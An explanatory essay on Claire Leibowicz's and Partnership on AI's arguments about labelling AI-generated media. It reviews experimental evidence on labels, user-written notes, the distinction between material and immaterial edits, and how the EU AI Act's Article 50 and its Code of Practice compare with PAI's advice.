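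The labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI-generated images, which they did 84.9% of the time with a label, compared with 82.1% without one. But people in the groups with labels were also more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. The published regression coefficients imply that they rejected these about three percentage points less often, which would roughly cancel out the gain. The groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims that came with AI-generated images. Overall, they were slightly worse than the control group at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

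People seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating labelled posts as false and unlabelled ones as true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra belief in false claims with human-made images. People may have trusted the platform to label all false content, which would be an implied truth effect. Or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older tricks such as photographs taken out of context.

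The study's design may have exaggerated the effect. The researchers told the control group that posts might contain AI-generated images, which could have made them suspicious of every image. The other groups heard instead that the platform had a system for labelling such images.

They found little sign of the general doubt that Leibowicz described. People who saw labels didn't reject more claims overall, as they should have if labels had made them suspicious of everything. Still, about two thirds of the people in the correctly labelled group thought they had noticed unlabelled AI-generated images, when there weren't any. The question may have suggested this to them, but many evidently didn't fully trust that an image without a label wasn't AI-generated. More than three quarters of the people who had seen labels still wanted them on real platforms.

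A ten-minute survey can't detect doubt that builds up over years, which is why Leibowicz called for measuring attitudes to information over time. The survey also measures belief in claims, while implied authenticity is primarily a belief about whether an image is real. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan designed a preregistered experiment that asked people how authentic unlabelled images seemed after they had seen labelled ones. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label content under EU law, cites this experiment both among studies in which labels help and among studies that question labels' effectiveness.

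*Drowning in AI Slop* also mentions recent studies in which engagement with labelled content declined, unlike in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. If creators expect to lose viewers, fewer will voluntarily disclose their use of AI, and more AI-made content will circulate without a label.

Labels may also lose their effect with repetition, which is often called label fatigue. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person a single unfamiliar label, but they cite earlier research suggesting that labels have less effect as people see more of them. Some platforms have told PAI that they would rather apply too many AI labels than too few. In the example of 1,000 images, 198 of the 200 labelled ones aren't deceptive. Viewers who learned to ignore the label would nearly always be right, but they would also ignore it on the two deceptive images.

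## What does she want platforms and lawmakers to do?

Leibowicz wants platforms and lawmakers to stop treating the presence of AI as the main thing audiences need to know. She argued this in a September 2024 article for Tech Policy Press. Her leading example was a deepfake from that July in which President Biden appeared to curse his opponents beside a fake PBS NewsHour label.

### Why "AI or not" is the wrong test

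A label that depends only on whether AI was used will mark some harmless content and miss some misleading content made without AI. Meta's "Made with AI" label, for example, appeared on photographs whose owners had only expanded the background. Meta then suggested that it would consider how much AI editing a picture contained, but Leibowicz thinks this is also the wrong test. She imagines a version of the Biden video in which a single word, a profanity, is AI-generated. The video would misrepresent his temperament even though almost all of it was genuine.

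Leibowicz understands why lawmakers favor labels based on whether AI was used. AI use is a technical fact, so a platform can report it without ruling on what the content means, and she calls it "politically pragmatic" to avoid giving a few companies that power. But how content was made is only a proxy for what it means, and people judge even a neutral label by who applied it. She wants labels that convey more about meaning, but she doesn't want to give technology companies more control over it. Her proposals are mostly attempts to get around this conflict.

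She wants companies to share what they know about the effects of labels. At a workshop that PAI held with NIST in March 2024, some industry participants said that most of the labels they had tested did more harm than good and made people distrust accurate content. Companies rarely publish such findings in detail. PAI was collecting case studies, but Leibowicz thought voluntary commitments weren't enough and wanted policies to support a shared database of results. This is probably her strongest proposal, since platforms can observe how people react to labels over months of ordinary use.

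The EU's Digital Services Act gives some idea of what mandatory reporting produces, because it requires platforms to submit statements of reasons to a database when they restrict content. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, counted about 153 million statements in the "synthetic media" category between September 2023 and April 2026. Platforms reported removing content in around 130 million of these, demoting it in 19 million and labeling it in only 1.4 million. Sekwenz warns that these figures can't show how often platforms label content outside the database, or that they restricted the content because it was synthetic. The figures also don't measure how audiences reacted, which is what Leibowicz wants to know.

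She also wants libraries and other trusted civic institutions to do more to teach people about AI and media. Researchers at OpenAI had told PAI that the public and policymakers might trust authenticity signals too much, and teaching could correct that. She asks for more research on which kinds of teaching are effective.

### Labels written by users

Her most unusual suggestion is to let audiences write labels themselves. On X, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts, including whether something is likely to be AI-generated. X shows a note only if enough raters from different sides of the political spectrum agree on it. Leibowicz also mentions TrustNet, a project by MIT computer scientists. Its browser extension lets people mark web content as accurate or inaccurate and see the judgments of sources they trust. A volunteer could point out that PBS never broadcast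 the Biden clip, which is more useful than saying that someone used AI, and no company would have to make the judgment.

The evidence she cites for Community Notes concerns their accuracy in fields such as health and science. Volunteers can check a medical claim against published research, but they may find nothing to check a new deepfake against. Sekwenz points out that users may be unable to recognise AI-generated content reliably and that some may make false accusations strategically. X's agreement rule offers some protection against partisan accusations, but it could also keep a correct note from appearing on a political fake that one side's supporters want to believe.

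Speed is another problem. In *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) cites a policymaker who told her that if verifying a deepfake takes four days, the news cycle has moved on and the fake has already had its effect. A Community Note needs a writer and then enough raters, so some delay is unavoidable. In the Biden case, PBS helped clear up the confusion by posting a statement on its official channels. Community Notes would probably be better at spreading such a statement than at discovering the fake. Because most posts don't get a note, notes could also have an implied truth effect, where readers assume that posts without one are true.

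### What people in the field told her

*Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz's own academic study, is based on 23 hour-long interviews. Thirteen were with people from organisations that had taken part in PAI's Synthetic Media Framework or its work on the governance of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build detection software. Seven of these people came from industry, three from civil society and three from the media. The other ten interviews were with policymakers, six in North America and four in Europe.

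The interviewees generally wanted labels to describe the type, degree and impact of an edit. One policymaker said that "synthetic or not is not the right question" because it distracts people from whether they should trust the content. Many expected all content to soon contain some AI. To identify the edits that matter, they suggested separating changes that a person chooses to make from mechanical changes that happen as media passes through ordinary software. They also suggested borrowing newsrooms' editorial standards for acceptable alterations.

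The interviewees agreed more about what was wrong with labels than about what should replace them. One wanted something like a recipe that showed everything that went into a piece of media. Others cited research in which audiences didn't care about the details of edits and wanted to know whether content was true or false. Leibowicz describes a tension between audiences, who benefit from simple verdicts, and the people who govern content, who want to avoid giving them. The study doesn't resolve this tension. A recipe is easier to defend as neutral, but most people may not read it.

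Leibowicz interviewed no ordinary viewers, so her study is weak evidence of what labels do, though it is good evidence of what insiders think. She led both PAI projects, worked full time at PAI and knew several of the interviewees professionally. She based her questions on themes she had found in the projects, so it is less surprising that people who had worked on them agreed with her about "AI or not". She discloses all this and says that PAI had no editorial control. She included the policymakers partly to hear from people who might be more critical. Several people she approached declined because of constraints from their employers, so the most guarded companies may be underrepresented.

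### Layered labels and provenance for everything

In June 2025, PAI published recommendations based on all 18 of its Framework case studies. Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) signed them in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, but describe them as PAI's own.

To address the tension between verdicts and descriptions, Leibowicz and Cardona propose disclosing information in layers. A viewer would first see a small, familiar icon, such as the "Cr" for Content Credentials. Clicking it would show where the content came from, who made it and which AI model they used, as far as privacy allows. Icons would be consistent across platforms, but each platform could design the next layer itself. High-risk content would get a more prominent label than lower-risk content. They also want automated ranking systems to consider several signals of trustworthiness, so that an AI label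 alone doesn't decide how many people see a post.

The high-risk category includes election content, for which they ask policymakers to consider strict disclosure requirements. It also includes child sexual abuse material, which no label could make acceptable. They recommend keeping this material out of training data and setting up dedicated response teams.

They also want provenance information for all media, including authentic photographs and recordings. This would help people recognise genuine material, and a provenance icon would no longer suggest that something was wrong with the picture. The drawback, as with any wide use of credentials, is that people would be more suspicious of content without them.

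### When is an edit material?

Leibowicz and Cardona ask for an industry-wide threshold that separates material edits, which change what content conveys, from immaterial ones. Partnership on AI had already sketched one in its unsigned *Towards Responsible AI Content*. It lists typical material uses of AI as content about elections and current events, photorealistic content, and edits that show people doing or saying things they didn't. Typical immaterial uses are colour correction, noise removal and aesthetic changes photographers commonly make.

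The Biden video with one generated word is an easy case. The edit is material regardless of its length because it makes him appear to say something he didn't say. PAI's test works better here than measuring how much of the video is AI-generated.

Colour correction is harder. Partnership on AI acknowledges that changing a politician's skin colour can be material. An editing tool could record "colours adjusted" both for that picture and for a slightly brightened holiday photograph. To tell them apart, a platform has to judge what the change means, which requires knowing who is in the picture and what the change suggests to viewers.

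Background expansion, the edit that triggered Meta's label, may also be material or immaterial. Adding sand to the edge of a beach portrait changes nothing important, but adding empty pavement around a political rally makes the turnout look poor, and adding people makes it look impressive. PAI's list would rightly treat the rally edit as material because the picture concerns current events. But read literally, the list would also treat the beach edit as material because the portrait is photorealistic. For realistic photographs, the test would then again depend almost entirely on whether AI was used.

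PAI accepts that a comprehensive definition is probably impossible because meaning depends on context. As a fallback, it recommends indirect disclosure for all media, so that people can see how something was made and judge for themselves. In its example, users who can easily see that an AI tool made a picture of a fire at a town hall may realise that it is safe to go to an event there. This is a good argument for provenance but an odd one for PAI, because those users need to know exactly whether the picture was made with AI.

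European officials have proposed using the type of edit to decide which images need hidden marking. According to the law firm Covington, the draft guidelines on the EU's AI Act exempted noise reduction and minor colour adjustments, but treated removing an object, altering a face or colourising a black-and-white picture as substantive. This test is easier to automate than PAI's, and if it marks a holiday photograph because a litter bin was removed, viewers needn't notice. For visible labels, the draft was closer to PAI's approach. According to a summary published by Mondaq, small technical edits normally don't create a deepfake, but edits that change meaning or context may, depending on the case. It seems sensible to use the type of edit for hidden marks and the change in meaning for visible labels, since a mistaken label does more harm than an unnecessary mark.

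### What European law now requires

Article 50 of the AI Act has separate rules for hidden marks and visible labels. Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Deployers, the people and organisations that use such systems professionally, must tell audiences when content is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For evidently artistic or satirical works, deployers can disclose deepfakes in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

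These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period is over, and providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

The law requires a visible label on only some content made with AI. To count as a deepfake, content must resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. This answers part of Leibowicz's objection, because a cosmetic AI edit will usually need no label. But the definition covers only content made or altered with AI, so someone who misleads people with an ordinary video editor has no duty to disclose it under Article 50.

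A Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. It is voluntary, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission also adopted final guidelines on 20 July. These aren't binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says they are intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

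### How the final Code compares with PAI's advice

PAI joined the working groups for the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* and published its advice while the Code was still a draft. Leibowicz didn't sign that advice, so it is best read as PAI's. Six independent experts, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, wrote the final version, which came out on 10 June 2026.

| Issue | PAI's advice | Final Code |
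|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Watermarks, fingerprints and signed metadata | Watermarks and signed metadata for most content; fingerprints optional |
| Detectors for hidden marks | No specific request in its published summary | Free, and public if the public may see the content; limits allowed for text |
| Detectors that look for unintended traces | Different levels of access for different users | Optional; companies may restrict them to experts |
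| Icon | A standard icon that leads to more information | An optional EU icon in three versions; interactive layer still in development |
| Marking built into AI models | Concern that a later draft had dropped it | Encouraged but not required |

Partnership on AI wanted an independent evaluation before any reduction from three layers. Under the Code, companies can rely on their own documented tests until recognised benchmarks exist, although authorities can review the results. Losing mandatory fingerprints is a modest setback, since a fingerprint match alone can't show that a file is unchanged. The lack of independent testing seems more serious, because a company has little reason to look hard for weaknesses in its own watermark.

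PAI worried about detectors that infer AI use from unintended traces, and the Code allows companies to restrict these. But forgers can also exploit open watermark detectors. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage limits on how often people can use them. For now, they allow companies to restrict detectors for watermarks in plain text to verified experts, because the results are less reliable.

There was a more basic disagreement about the icon. WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* argued that the draft didn't commit to either of two reasonable designs. The first was a neutral icon that people could click to see how content was made, similar to PAI's proposal. It would be quick to introduce, but users would have to interpret the details themselves. The second was to label content "AI-generated" or "AI-manipulated", which is easier to understand but requires shared definitions.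 WITNESS complained that the draft asked for these categories without defining them, so platforms could label the same video differently.

The final Code still offers both designs. One icon says "AI generated", another says "AI modified", and a third says only "AI" and can lead to more information. In user tests in several EU countries, icons with explicit text were clearer and easier to notice. This is a good reason to use words, but the words still need definitions. Bontcheva and colleagues leave a task force to find common ways to describe how AI modified something and to develop the interactive layer. Until that work is done, WITNESS's objection still has some merit.

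### Would these rules reach people who want to deceive?

In *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, Lisinska and Castro argue that mandatory labels for all AI content would be impractical and do little about disinformation or harmful deepfakes. They prefer measures that target those problems directly, and voluntary C2PA labels for all online content. Their position on voluntary labels is close to that of Leibowicz and Cardona, who also want provenance for authentic media.

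WITNESS points out that anyone can download an open-weight AI model and run it privately, and that informal users of these models, including people who spread disinformation, have no duty to mark or label anything. It wanted developers to build marking into the models during training, and the websites that host models to preserve that marking or add their own. PAI also regretted that the second draft had dropped model-level marking, though it accepted that a mandate could burden open-source and smaller developers.

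Model-level marking would work when people download a model and use it unchanged. A determined group could still modify the model or use an older one without marks, so Lisinska and Castro are right that disclosure rules won't stop the most capable deceivers. That is a reason to add other measures. In her article, Leibowicz supports rules against impersonation, such as the NO FAKES Act then before the US Senate, and ways to verify that users are real people while keeping them anonymous.

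### Voluntary guidance and PAI's independence

Some of the harshest criticism of voluntary guidance comes from Leibowicz's own interviewees. One policymaker called voluntary commitments "all bogus". An industry interviewee who had worked on such commitments said they don't motivate action, though they reveal what the signatories want. Others defended voluntary guidance because organisations like PAI can develop it quickly and lawmakers can then build on it. The EU Code, which includes layered marking and a common icon, partly fits that description of lawmakers building on voluntary guidance. But WITNESS and many others also took part in the drafting, so the overlap doesn't show how much influence PAI had.

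PAI's closeness to industry is a separate concern. Leibowicz acknowledges in *Regulating Reality* that it has frustrated some people, and cites Access Now, a digital rights group that resigned from PAI in 2020. One civil society interviewee said PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but thought PAI had just enough distance from the company. Leibowicz argues that this tension is typical of organisations that bring companies and their critics together, and that it makes PAI more interesting to study, though neither point would make PAI's advice more independent.

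The EU negotiations are some evidence that PAI doesn't simply follow its corporate backers. Google, one of its founders, complained that many provisions in the second draft were disproportionate or lacked a clear legal basis, while PAI wanted more layers of marking and regretted the loss of model-level rules. However, many companies back both PAI and C2PA, and PAI can disagree with them about the details of disclosure while still sharing their preference for disclosure over more restrictive rules.
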